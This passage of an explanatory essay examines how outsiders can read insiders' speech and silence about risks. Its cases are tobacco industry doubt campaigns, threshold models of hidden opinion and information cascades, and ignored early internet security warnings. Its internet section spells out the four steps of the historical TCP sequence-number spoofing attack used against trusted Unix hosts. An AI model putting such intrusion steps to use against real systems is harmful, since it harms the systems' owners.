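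The denials continued in public. The epidemiologists Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn had followed 188,000 men aged 50 to 70, and in 1955 they reported on the 8,105 who had died. They found far more lung cancer among the heavy smokers. The committee's chairman, Timothy Hartnett, replied that the study did not establish cause and effect, according to a newspaper story of the time, *Cause of Lung Cancer*. Little was still disputing the statistics in 1960, two years after the visitors' tour. In *A Brief Review* he wrote of "enthusiasts" who accepted them as proof, and joked that if one habit caused so many diseases, Saint George might hesitate to tackle the dragon.

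### Paying for doubt

The committee did fund real science, including research by Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues find no fault with his methods. His work was useful to the cigarette companies because it gave people something else to blame. But asbestos could not explain why smokers got lung cancer so much more often than non-smokers, since most people in both groups had never worked with it.

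The leaded gasoline case showed how funding can select experts. The tobacco companies also used funding to choose which questions scientists studied, so a scientist could spend a career on the committee's money without testing whether cigarettes were dangerous. According to the European Environment Agency, lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled how the industry designed its research and what it released.

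In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up favourable research. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes a 1993 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Hill and Knowlton had installed the supposedly independent committee one floor below the firm's offices, with one of the firm's staff as executive director. The firm also published a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". That was presumably true, but nobody had claimed that only smokers got lung cancer, and Doll and Hill had found non-smokers with the disease too.

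In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote in a memo to its president that the industry had for nearly twenty years followed a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the passage from the court record.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to see whether such a strategy could work without anyone faking data. It has the same basic design as the heart-drug model in the section on leaded gasoline. Scientists compare a familiar treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that is slightly better, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation adds policy makers, who run no trials but listen to some of the scientists, and a propagandist, who searches all the scientists' results and shows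 the policy makers only those in which the new treatment looks worse.

The numbers in this example of one round are invented but typical. The new treatment works 55% of the time, and the alternative hypothesis is that it works 45% of the time. Twenty scientists each test it on 10 patients. By bad luck, about 5 of them will see it fail in more than half of their patients. A policy maker who starts out 25% confident in the new treatment hears directly from 10 of the scientists, who report a total of 55 successes in 100 trials. That multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and should raise the policy maker's confidence to 71%. But the propagandist also sends the 5 unlucky studies, which have about 17 or 18 successes in 50 trials and divide the odds by about 20. The policy maker ends up 11% confident, even though every result was real and the policy maker applied Bayes' rule to the results correctly.

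The policy maker's one avoidable mistake was counting some studies twice, having probably already heard about half of the unlucky ones. Someone who spotted the repeats would end up about 35% confident, which is still far below 71% but a move in the right direction. In the simulations, the propagandist was also weaker when policy makers didn't double-count.

The best protection for an outsider who receives a folder of reassuring studies is to find out how many studies there were altogether. If the new treatment were worse, about 10 of the 20 studies should have come out against it, rather than 5. A policy maker who knew that the propagandist had sent every unfavourable study, and that there were 20 studies in all, could ignore the details and use only the count of 5 in 20. That count multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment by about 15 and raises confidence in it from 25% to 83%.

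The simulations also show that selective sharing works best when studies are small, because large ones seldom give misleading results by chance. With 1,000 patients instead of 10, fewer than one study in a thousand would mislead. Selective sharing also works better when policy makers listen to few scientists. If they listen to a fixed number, having more scientists in the field can help the propagandist, who then has more misleading results to choose from.

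A propagandist can also run trials and publish only the convenient ones, which works best when each study is as small as possible. If 1,000 studies had one patient each, about 450 would show a failure that the propagandist could publish. Selective sharing is often the better method because other people pay for the research and nobody can dismiss it as the industry's own.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, policy makers heard only from a journalist who always reported one result for each side. They still reached the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and balance never made them more accurate. From 1949 to 1987, a rule required US broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the rule to get airtime.

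This model doesn't fit lung cancer well. Selective sharing works best when the true difference is small, and the difference between smokers and non-smokers was enormous. Large studies consistently found it, so the industry had few studies to share that had missed it by chance. That may be why its publicity relied so much on nuns, asbestos and the meaning of "proof". Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone can't show that propaganda delayed action on smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians, so the delay might have been long even without propaganda.

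### DeNoble's rats

By 1980 the industry's public position on addiction also conflicted with its own research. That year Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. He described his work there in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*, a sworn statement for the government's lawsuit. His job was to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. The project was based on the assumption that people smoked mainly for that effect, and he never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

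DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele put rats in a chamber with two levers, one that delivered nicotine into a vein and one that did nothing. The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it, and they pressed more often when the researchers cut the dose. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, so they were pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain.

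The fact that rats would give themselves nicotine did not prove that it was addictive in people. Rats work less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and DeNoble himself wrote memos explaining that self-administration is only one sign of addictiveness. But government scientists used the same test to judge whether a drug was likely to be abused, and rats don't work very hard for alcohol either, though people become addicted to it.

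The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper for publication in September 1983, but in July DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He had already presented the research at headquarters, where the only question came from a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". That November the company's president toured the laboratory and asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addicting, and a company lawyer told DeNoble, "Don't answer that question."

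On 5 April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He heard that this was because the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement, and in 1985 the company refused him permission to publish. He and Mele submitted two papers anyway in 1986. One was published, but they withdrew the other, the lever study, for a second time after a company lawyer sent threatening letters.

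DeNoble testified to Congress on 28 April 1994, two weeks after the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn before the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. About four weeks before DeNoble's testimony, the subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, had released the withdrawn paper. Philip Morris said then that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that he had published some studies of nicotine, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. He had published a paper on nicotine in 1981, but Philip Morris shared his laboratory's work selectively. The only study he remembered the company encouraging him to publish was one in which rats showed no change in behaviour when the nicotine stopped. His manager called that result the most important "for PM and the industry".

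DeNoble was a government witness recalling events from twenty years earlier, so an outsider might reasonably want evidence beyond his word, and there is some. According to a company memo from March 1983, much of his work was so sensitive that only directors and vice-presidents could see it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) confirmed that the paper had passed review and that he had then withdrawn it, "inexplicably" as it seemed to outsiders. The memo also helps explain why other company scientists said nothing about the rats, since most of them were not allowed to know about the work.

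### Wigand's agreement

Jeffrey Wigand headed research and development at Brown & Williamson, another large cigarette company, until it dismissed him in 1993. He agreed to keep its secrets in exchange for severance pay. Later that year the company accused him of breaking the agreement and cut off his benefits. He then signed a stricter agreement to get back the health insurance his family depended on.

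In 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The network held it back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue CBS for inducing him to break his contract. Such a contract can therefore silence people who never signed it. Wigand then testified under oath in a lawsuit that Mississippi had brought against the industry. After the *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, CBS broadcast the interview.

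Wigand said that the company's chief executive knew nicotine was addictive, despite telling Congress otherwise, and that lawyers had rewritten the minutes of a scientific meeting about safer cigarettes. Brown & Williamson denied his claims, sued him and hired investigators to look for damaging episodes in his past. Outsiders could check his account against documents he had not supplied, so they did not have to rely on their opinion of him. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at one of the company's law firms, had copied thousands of pages. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, a 1995 analysis of those and other papers, concluded that lawyers had steered scientists away from some lines of research.

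### What an outsider could have worked out in 1960

An outsider in 1960 had none of these documents. Company scientists were silent and company spokesmen denied the risk, but independent epidemiologists were saying openly that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute said the causal link was established "beyond a reasonable doubt", as *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts. The Surgeon General had made two similar statements. By 1962 the Medical Research Council in Britain, the World Health Organization and official bodies in Canada and the Netherlands had agreed, according to a list in the Atlantic Monthly.

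The table gives rough likelihood ratios for what an outsider could see. The probabilities are guesses, but only very different ones would change the conclusion.

| Observation | Chance if smoking causes lung cancer | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesmen deny the risk | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Company scientists publish nothing that clears cigarettes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
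| An independent expert body says smoking is a cause | 60% | 5% | 12 |

An outsider who started at 20% would reach about 82%, almost entirely because of the third row. The other expert bodies add less than they would if they were independent, since they had read many of the same studies. If all of them together counted as two independent opinions, the probability would be about 98%. The second row counts against the companies, because a firm whose scientists had cleared its product would probably have published the results. The effect is small, since an outsider couldn't tell whether the companies had done the research.

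Independent opinion was not unanimous. The N.Z. Press Association's *Causes of Lung Cancer* reported that in 1955 Elmer Hess, president-elect of the American Medical Association, said on television that he did not think cigarettes had much to do with lung cancer. His evidence was that he had smoked all his life and couldn't see that it had done him much harm. The association itself was still noncommittal in 1959. Mother Jones offers an explanation based on the recollection of Morton Levin, a New York health official. Levin said that at the association's 1960 convention, a trustee demanded silence on smoking because senators from tobacco states had threatened to vote against the doctors on Medicare, the proposed public health insurance for the elderly.

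Ronald Fisher was a more serious dissenter. He was one of the founders of modern statistics, and he attacked the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in several articles, including *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958). He suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but an outsider could still check whether anyone had answered his arguments.

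In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a detailed reply to the critics. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking isn't the cause, then whatever is the cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers. For example, if 10% of non-smokers carried Fisher's gene, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it. Nobody had found such a factor. An outsider could follow this argument with only arithmetic, and it deserved more weight than any number of statements from either side.

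The visitors' report of 1958 would not have added much to this case, because the researchers they met had largely formed their opinions from the same published studies. It is useful as evidence about honesty, since it shows that people who worked for or advised the industry did not believe what its spokesmen were saying. DeNoble's experiments, by contrast, produced new evidence about nicotine that outsiders lacked and could have used.

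### Who chose the documents

Leaked papers are also a selection, and the leaker can mislead readers in the same way as the propagandist in the model. Suppose that a company's 1,000 researchers write 100 memos each and that 1% of the memos express alarm. A leaker who copied only those would have 1,000 alarming memos, and a reader could easily conclude that the whole staff was alarmed. Such a collection can prove a specific fact, such as that an executive received a certain study, but it is poor evidence of what most employees thought unless the reader knows how the leaker chose the memos.

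The Brown & Williamson papers came from several people with different motives. Williams had taken his from lawyers who were preparing to defend the company, so they probably contained a disproportionate amount of embarrassing material. Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* describes how the collection then grew to about 10,000 pages. The additions included documents that Congress had requested, papers from a former chief scientist of British American Tobacco, and documents that Brown & Williamson released to counter stories in the press.

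Court-ordered disclosure is usually less one-sided, because companies have to produce whatever the other side asks for, including dull and favourable documents. But they can only produce what still exists. The U.S. Department of Justice lists a 2004 court order about destroyed evidence that names eleven senior executives and officers of Philip Morris. When DeNoble returned to his laboratory a week after it closed, all the data was gone.

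Even a complete archive would need careful reading, because people also hide their opinions from colleagues, and some employees write memos with a future lawsuit in mind. DeNoble's managers asked him to review the reports in which public health bodies had called nicotine addictive. They told him to write as if he were an academic who knew nothing of the company's research, so that Philip Morris would have a response ready if it needed one. A researcher who found those reviews in the files might mistake them for DeNoble's private opinion.

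## Allow for opinion that people hide from one another

The tobacco researchers of 1958 told visitors from their own industry what they really thought about smoking. In some workplaces, people hide their opinions even from the colleague at the next desk. They stay quiet because nobody else seems worried and they don't want to be the odd one out, not because a contract or order requires it. This kind of silence leaves few memos that could leak, and it can end within days.

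### How ten worried people can all stay silent

In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled the country, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Shah's opponents from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. The economist Timur Kuran collected such misjudgements to show that major revolutions can surprise their own leaders, and proposed an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989).

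Kuran distinguishes what people want in private, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from what they say they want in public. Preference falsification means stating a different view or wish in public because of social pressure. In Kuran's model, people choose what to say by considering how others will reward or punish them for taking a side, and a side with more supporters has more to offer. They also consider how much they dislike misrepresenting themselves, especially when their private and public views are far apart. They don't speak to change the outcome, because they know one voice makes almost no difference.

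Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. The more strongly people sympathize, the lower their thresholds. Everyone in Kuran's model publicly backs one side or the other. Insiders can also say nothing, which takes less lying, so they can probably hide a view more comfortably than Kuran's citizens could.

Suppose ten insiders all believe a risk claim, and their thresholds for speaking are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Two of them would speak as soon as one other person had, but nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent and an outsider counts no endorsers.

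Now suppose one of the 1s becomes a 0, perhaps because that person has just decided to retire. They speak, which leads the person whose threshold is 1 to speak, then the person whose threshold is 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. The average threshold has only fallen from 4.6 to 4.5, and nobody has changed their mind about the technology or learned anything new about it.

Greater worry might not have had this effect. In Kuran's model, growing discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one by itself, because even very unhappy people may refuse to go first. All ten insiders could become more alarmed and still say nothing, as long as nobody's threshold fell to 0.

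*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a larger example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. A hundred people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99, all end up joining in. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 would act. A crowd in which everybody has a threshold of 1 is much more willing to act than either of these, but nobody would act because everyone would be waiting for someone else to start.

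These examples undermine the assumption that each believer decides independently whether to speak, which the earlier calculation used to work out how strongly total silence counts as evidence. Suppose each of ten believers has a 10% chance of being willing to go first, and the rest always follow once one person speaks. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so on average 65% of believers speak. An outsider who knew that average and treated the ten as independent would put the chance of total silence at less than one in 30,000. The outsider would then take silence as near proof that the insiders were not worried, even though ten worried insiders would all stay silent about a third of the time.

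### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group hold a view and most believe that the others do not. For example, when a lecturer asks whether there are any questions, a class may stay silent even though all the students are lost. Each student knows that their own silence hides confusion but takes everyone else's for understanding. Insiders in this state misread their colleagues' silence in the same way that an outsider might misread the silence of the whole group.

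They could find out by asking around. According to Kuran, they don't because the person who runs a poll spends time and money on it, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, ran such a poll in Saudi Arabia. They privately asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. On average, the men guessed that 63% of the others in their session had said yes. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Afterwards, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

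The average man in this study expected a majority to agree with him, so the misperception was too mild to meet the definition of pluralistic ignorance. Correcting it still changed behaviour. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but the pattern differed markedly for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. Insiders may likewise misjudge their colleagues' views on one risk claim but not on a closely related one.

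American students make a similar mistake about alcohol. Most believe their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some first-year students discuss this misperception, while others discussed how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, those who had discussed the misperception reported drinking less than the others. This evidence is weaker than the Saudi study's because it relies on what students said about their own drinking.

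### Why it matters that everyone sees the list

Learning that your colleagues agree with you may not be enough to make you speak. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom are engineers who are all worried, and each will speak only if both of the others do. A pollster emails each of them separately to say all three are worried. Ruth now knows that Sam and Tom are worried, but she doesn't know that Sam got the same email. If Sam still thinks Tom is unworried, Sam will keep quiet, and if Ruth speaks she will expose herself for nothing. So Ruth waits, and the others wait for the same reason.

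The pollster can remove this doubt by putting all three addresses on a single email. Each engineer can then see that the others know, and can see that the others can see it too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

An open letter with visible signatures creates common knowledge, and its organisers can also spare people from going first by holding it back until enough have signed. The ten insiders with thresholds of 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 would otherwise say nothing. If the organisers promise to publish only once they have two names, both people with a threshold of 1 can sign, since neither will appear alone, and the other eight then follow. A long list of signatures can therefore appear overnight just because somebody organised a letter, though an outsider might suppose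 that something alarming had just happened inside the company.

Publishing a number can also backfire. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes Susanne Lohmann's analysis of the Leipzig protests that helped bring down the East German government. Even a small protest could reveal strong opposition if it was larger than people expected, and the next one could then be far bigger. But if turnout fell a little short when people expected a large protest, the movement could suddenly collapse. Forty signatures might therefore encourage worried colleagues at a company where everyone expected ten, but discourage them where everyone expected four hundred.

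### When people copy the first speakers

The speakers discussed so far had all been worried for some time. But a wave of endorsements can also come from people who follow the first few speakers and set aside what they know themselves. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 as an information cascade, in which it is rational for someone to make the same choice whatever their own evidence shows.

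Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and many others take turns testing a device that is 50% likely to be dangerous. Each test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each tester announces "dangerous" or "safe" and wants only to be right. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but sees only their own test result.

Ann announces her result. If Bob's result matches hers, he announces the same thing. If it doesn't, the two results cancel out, and we assume he announces his own. Either way, the others can work out what both tests showed.

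Suppose Ann and Bob both say "dangerous", but Carol's test comes out safe. With two results against one, the device is still 70% likely to be dangerous, so she says "dangerous" too. She would have said that whatever her test had shown, so the next tester learns nothing from her and faces the same choice, as does everyone after that. Even if a thousand people called the device dangerous, an outsider would have evidence from only two tests.

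If Ann and Bob disagree, their results cancel out and Carol starts afresh. Sooner or later a pair of testers agrees, and everyone after them follows. The chance that this pair is wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A hundred independent tests that all showed danger would multiply the odds of danger by more than 10^36, but a hundred endorsements in a cascade multiply them by only 5.4. The outcome can also depend on the order in which results happen to arrive. If the first four are danger, danger, safe and safe, everyone says "dangerous", but reversing the order would make everyone say "safe".

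Cascades can produce silence as well as speech. Patients on the US waiting list for a kidney are offered one only after everyone ahead of them has refused it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhang, who found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and refused in turn, so kidneys went unused despite a severe shortage. A new engineer who finds the senior staff unworried may reason the same way and sincerely give up their own worry rather than hide it.

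Cascades form only when people express their views coarsely, such as with a yes or no. If Ann, Bob and Carol had each announced an exact probability or published their test results, each would have revealed something about their test, and no cascade would have formed. People can only sign a letter or not, so they are especially likely to copy one another. An outsider learns more from twenty insiders who each give a probability and a reason than from two hundred who sign the same letter.

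A modest piece of public news can also overturn a cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. People who ignore the crowd help too, because, as *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) explains, acting on their own evidence reveals it to everyone who comes later. A lone rebutter who has run a test is therefore useful even if wrong.

### Telling hidden belief from imitation

A third possible reason for a wave of endorsements is that it can become risky not to join a cause once it is winning. Many of the people who marched against the Shah had done well under his rule and had much to lose under a religious government. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments persecute some of their own supporters partly because they suspect that many joined insincerely. The last people to sign a letter may also be hiding their real opinion, as the first signatories once did.

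An outsider can look for signs that distinguish these explanations.

| What to look at | Long-held belief coming out | Copying | New pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated private records from before the wave | Already worried | No clear view, or mixed ones | Unworried |
| Reasons people give | Varied, and drawn from their own work | The early speakers' reasons | Brief or vague |
| What set off the wave | Speaking became safer, or people learned how many agreed | One or two respected people spoke | Silence became costly |
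| What happens if the first speakers' evidence proves faulty | Few withdraw | Many withdraw | Few withdraw while the pressure lasts |
| Answers given in confidence | Same as in public | Same as in public | Less worried than in public |

Dated records can be strong evidence. Suppose that 60% of insiders who had long been worried would have left a note of it somewhere, compared with 10% of insiders who were only copying others. An outsider picks ten speakers at random and finds such notes from five of them. That result is 135 times as probable if all the speakers had long been worried as if they were all copying. Most real waves probably include both kinds of speaker, so the true ratio would be smaller. The notes would be very weak evidence if the speakers had volunteered them, because people with an old email that proves them right are the most likely to come forward.

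Everyone who signs a letter endorses the same words, so the shared wording is no evidence that they have the same reasons. The useful evidence is how each signatory explains the decision when a reporter calls them separately.

If people held the belief all along, it may be better evidence than an ordinary consensus. People who hid their opinions from one another can't have picked them up from one another, so their errors are likely to be less correlated, although they may all have learned the same mistake at university.

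### Is hidden opinion more than a good excuse?

Anyone whose claim has few endorsers can say that most insiders secretly agree. They can attribute silence to fear and speech to overcoming it, so that either one counts as support. Earl Warren made the same mistake in 1942, when he took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as evidence that they were planning it.

Kuran notes that hidden opinion is much easier to find after a revolution. Once the old order has fallen, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against it, and officials who served it will say they did so out of fear. Historians also make errors, because facts that point towards a revolution come to mind more easily than other facts once it has happened. Marxist historians of the Russian Revolution noticed the strikes before 1917, but tended to overlook that strikes had been far less common in the decade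 before the revolution than in the decade before that. People also expect great events to have great causes, so a food queue and a few badly chosen regiments don't seem enough to explain the revolution.

Kuran thinks people failed to foresee these revolutions because the facts they needed were spread across millions of minds and nobody could add them up, not because they were stupid. *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995) argued that such surprises would continue. In the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologist Randall Collins defended prediction with the example of the Soviet collapse, which he had forecast years earlier from the strain of holding together an overextended empire. If pressures visible from outside cause such changes, hidden opinion may explain little more than when they happen.

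Some of the opinion may also have been new. Kuran credits Khomeini with persuading Iranians of nearly every kind that they would be better off under an Islamic government. To the extent that he did, the crowds of 1979 were expressing new opinions as well as ones they had already held in 1977.

Another criticism, from Bikhchandani and colleagues, is that in models like Kuran's, a small shock has a large effect only if the group happens to be close to a tipping point. Kuran's diagrams include a society in which no change in expectations could start a revolution, and another in which everyone would join once they expected more than 20% to do so. Both look calm from outside. The theory therefore shows that silence can hide a coming wave of dissent, but it gives an outsider no reason to think that any particular silence does.

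Macy and Evtushenko object that real people don't follow a threshold exactly. In their version of Granovetter's model, the chance that a person acts is

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the share of the group already acting, both in per cent, and m is how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With a little randomness of this kind, the outcome depended much less on whether one particular person was missing. It also became possible for somebody to start a wave by acting before their threshold was reached.

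If m is 0.2, one of the values they use, the ten silent insiders would be unlikely to stay silent for long. Someone who needs one other speaker has a threshold of 10%, and so a 12% chance of speaking anyway in each round of the model. The chance that at least one of the ten speaks is about 24% per round, or 94% over ten rounds. The first speaker might give up before anyone followed, and nobody knows whether a round corresponds to a week or a year. Still, the longer a silence lasts, the less likely it is that everyone is waiting for just one other person.

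A proper test has to measure private opinion before a wave of open dissent begins. The Saudi researchers did this and then changed only what the men knew about one another, so their study supports the mechanism better than any revolution does. But those men were making a family decision, with no employer watching. For AI, outsiders can compare confidential surveys of researchers with the public statements that company staff made in 2026. Later sections cover both.

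Kuran hoped that surveys would eventually reveal how close a society was to revolution, and thought that work at the Allensbach Institute in Germany was promising. But publishing the answer could make it out of date, by starting the revolution or prompting the government to prevent it. Similarly, if an AI company told its staff that 80% of them were privately worried, many might speak out within the week, or the managers might decide not to repeat the survey.

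## Look for warnings that were given and ignored: early internet security

An outsider can mistake an unheard warning for silence. Specialists often publish their worries in conference papers, technical memos and committee reports, which few voters or journalists read. So it helps to check whether and where insiders spoke up before asking why they said nothing.

The engineers who built and studied the early internet wrote for decades about how easy it was to break into networked computers. They had no exit agreements to worry about and shared their opinions openly with one another. But an outsider who relied on newspapers could have missed most of what they wrote.

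### Ware's two environments

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that organisations began to share them, with many people using one machine at once, often over telephone lines from terminals in other buildings. In April 1967 Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, chaired a conference session on how information might leak out of such machines. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) went through a typical system part by part and described how a spy could tap the lines, an operator could replace the protective software with a rigged copy, and a clever user could alter the system without its programmers noticing.

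He also noted that military secrets came with rules and penalties, whereas users of a commercial network might answer to no common authority. He expected owners of private information to want protection only against threats they could see, even if far more sophisticated attacks were possible.

That year the Defense Department set up a task force on the problem, with Ware as chairman. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which vetted people used guarded terminals on protected lines, but not an open one, which lacked those safeguards. The members had no significant disagreement about this. One of them was Lawrence Roberts of ARPA, the department's research agency, who was then in charge of building the Arpanet. That network grew into the internet, which is almost entirely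 open in this sense.

The department classified the report as confidential. According to a note at the front, it contained nothing that a computer expert or a good technical library couldn't supply, but readers would take it for official policy because government agencies had contributed. Ware (2000) recalled that it stayed classified for nine years. An outsider looking for official warnings in 1975 would not have found this one, for reasons unrelated to what the experts thought.

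Ware stated his own opinions publicly, though. His paper *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970) argued that companies running data banks might neither know nor care what their clients did with personal files. He wanted safeguards in place before data banks spread.

### A memo among colleagues

Arpanet engineers discussed its design in numbered memos called Requests for Comments. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, sent round number 602. Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, gave three reasons why the network was easy to abuse:

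- People chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their first names.
- Anyone with the right phone number could dial in without giving a name, and people passed the numbers around freely.
- Many people still enjoyed the challenge of breaking in, even though "everyone knows that it's easy to break systems".

In the previous few weeks, intruders had crashed at least two major computers, and two Los Angeles high school students had obtained the master password to a third. Metcalfe suspected there were more break-ins than anyone knew about.

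If everyone on the network already knew the computers were easy to break into, an engineer had little reason to announce it. Researchers publish what is new to their colleagues, so a danger the whole field takes for granted may appear in fewer papers than a disputed one. Outsiders can learn of such dangers from passing remarks, jokes and complaints like Metcalfe's.

### How to forge a sender's address

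The history of one flaw shows what insiders understood and when. Data crosses the internet in packets, each labelled with a source address. The sender writes that address and can forge it, like the return address on an envelope. But Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, let a computer keep a list of trusted machines and run commands labelled with their addresses without requiring a password.

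There was an accidental safeguard. When one computer opens a connection to another, the second replies with a starting number, and the first must send that number back. The reply goes to the address on the label, so a forger who has borrowed somebody else's address never sees it. The forger can still get in if the number is predictable, as Bellovin, in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, explains. The attack has four steps:

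1. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the target and notes the number in its reply.
2. The attacker sends a second request, this time labelled with the address of a machine that the target trusts.
3. The target sends its next number to the trusted machine. The attacker doesn't see it but can calculate it.
4. The attacker sends back the calculated number under the borrowed address, followed by a command, which the target carries out.

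The trusted machine would normally cancel a connection it did not start. The attacker can prevent this by flooding it with requests, or by waiting until it is down for maintenance.

In one version of Berkeley Unix, the starting sequence number rose by 128 every second and by another 64 with each new connection. If the attacker's own connection got the number 50,000, a forged request a second later would get 50,192. Raising the number faster hardly helped, because even at the official rate of about 250,000 a second, an attacker who could time the exchange to within a hundredth of a second had only 2,500 numbers to choose from. At five seconds a guess, the attacker could make 17,280 guesses in a day, with about a 99.9% chance that at least one was right.

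Robert T. Morris described this attack in a Bell Labs technical report dated 25 February 1985. Steven Bellovin, who also worked there, analysed it in a journal in April 1989 along with other flaws in the internet's protocols, the rules by which its computers communicate. Bellovin says the attack still received little attention elsewhere until Kevin Mitnick used it to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. *More on the new CERT advisory* (Bellovin, 1995) was written the day after the story reached the front page of *The New York Times* in January 1995, nearly ten years after Morris's report. According to *Network World*, manufacturers generally tried to fix the flaw only after Mitnick's break-in, and they left out some of the protections Bellovin had recommended.

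Bellovin later heard that experts with security clearances had also analysed these numbers and concluded that such attacks were not feasible. If this hearsay is true, those experts knew less about such attacks than someone who had read the Bell Labs reports.

Some older machines on the network would reveal their current numbers to anyone who asked, and he himself left this out of the 1989 paper to avoid pointing attackers at them. Insiders can stay silent about a danger because it is real, and outsiders can't tell that they are doing so.

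### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It exploited bugs in two common programs, guessed passwords and used the lists of trusted machines. It did not need to forge addresses, because other computers accepted its commands once it was running on a machine they trusted. Many machines were running so many copies that they could do nothing else.

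Most accounts say 6,000 computers were infected. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis trace this figure to two MIT officials, who told a television crew on the second evening that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 10% was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then wrote that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

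The share of vulnerable machines varied from place to place, so MIT was not a representative sample. The GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that a Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the number of infected machines at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000 machines. Nobody made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

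Some warnings went unheard that night even among experts who all wanted the worm stopped. Morris phoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who at 3:34 in the morning anonymously posted three steps for stopping the program. The network was so disrupted that the message took more than a day to get through. At about eight o'clock, Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out one of the ways the worm was getting in and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours. That afternoon, Eugene Spafford of Purdue University warned that the first repair was not enough by itself. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours but had not publicised it.

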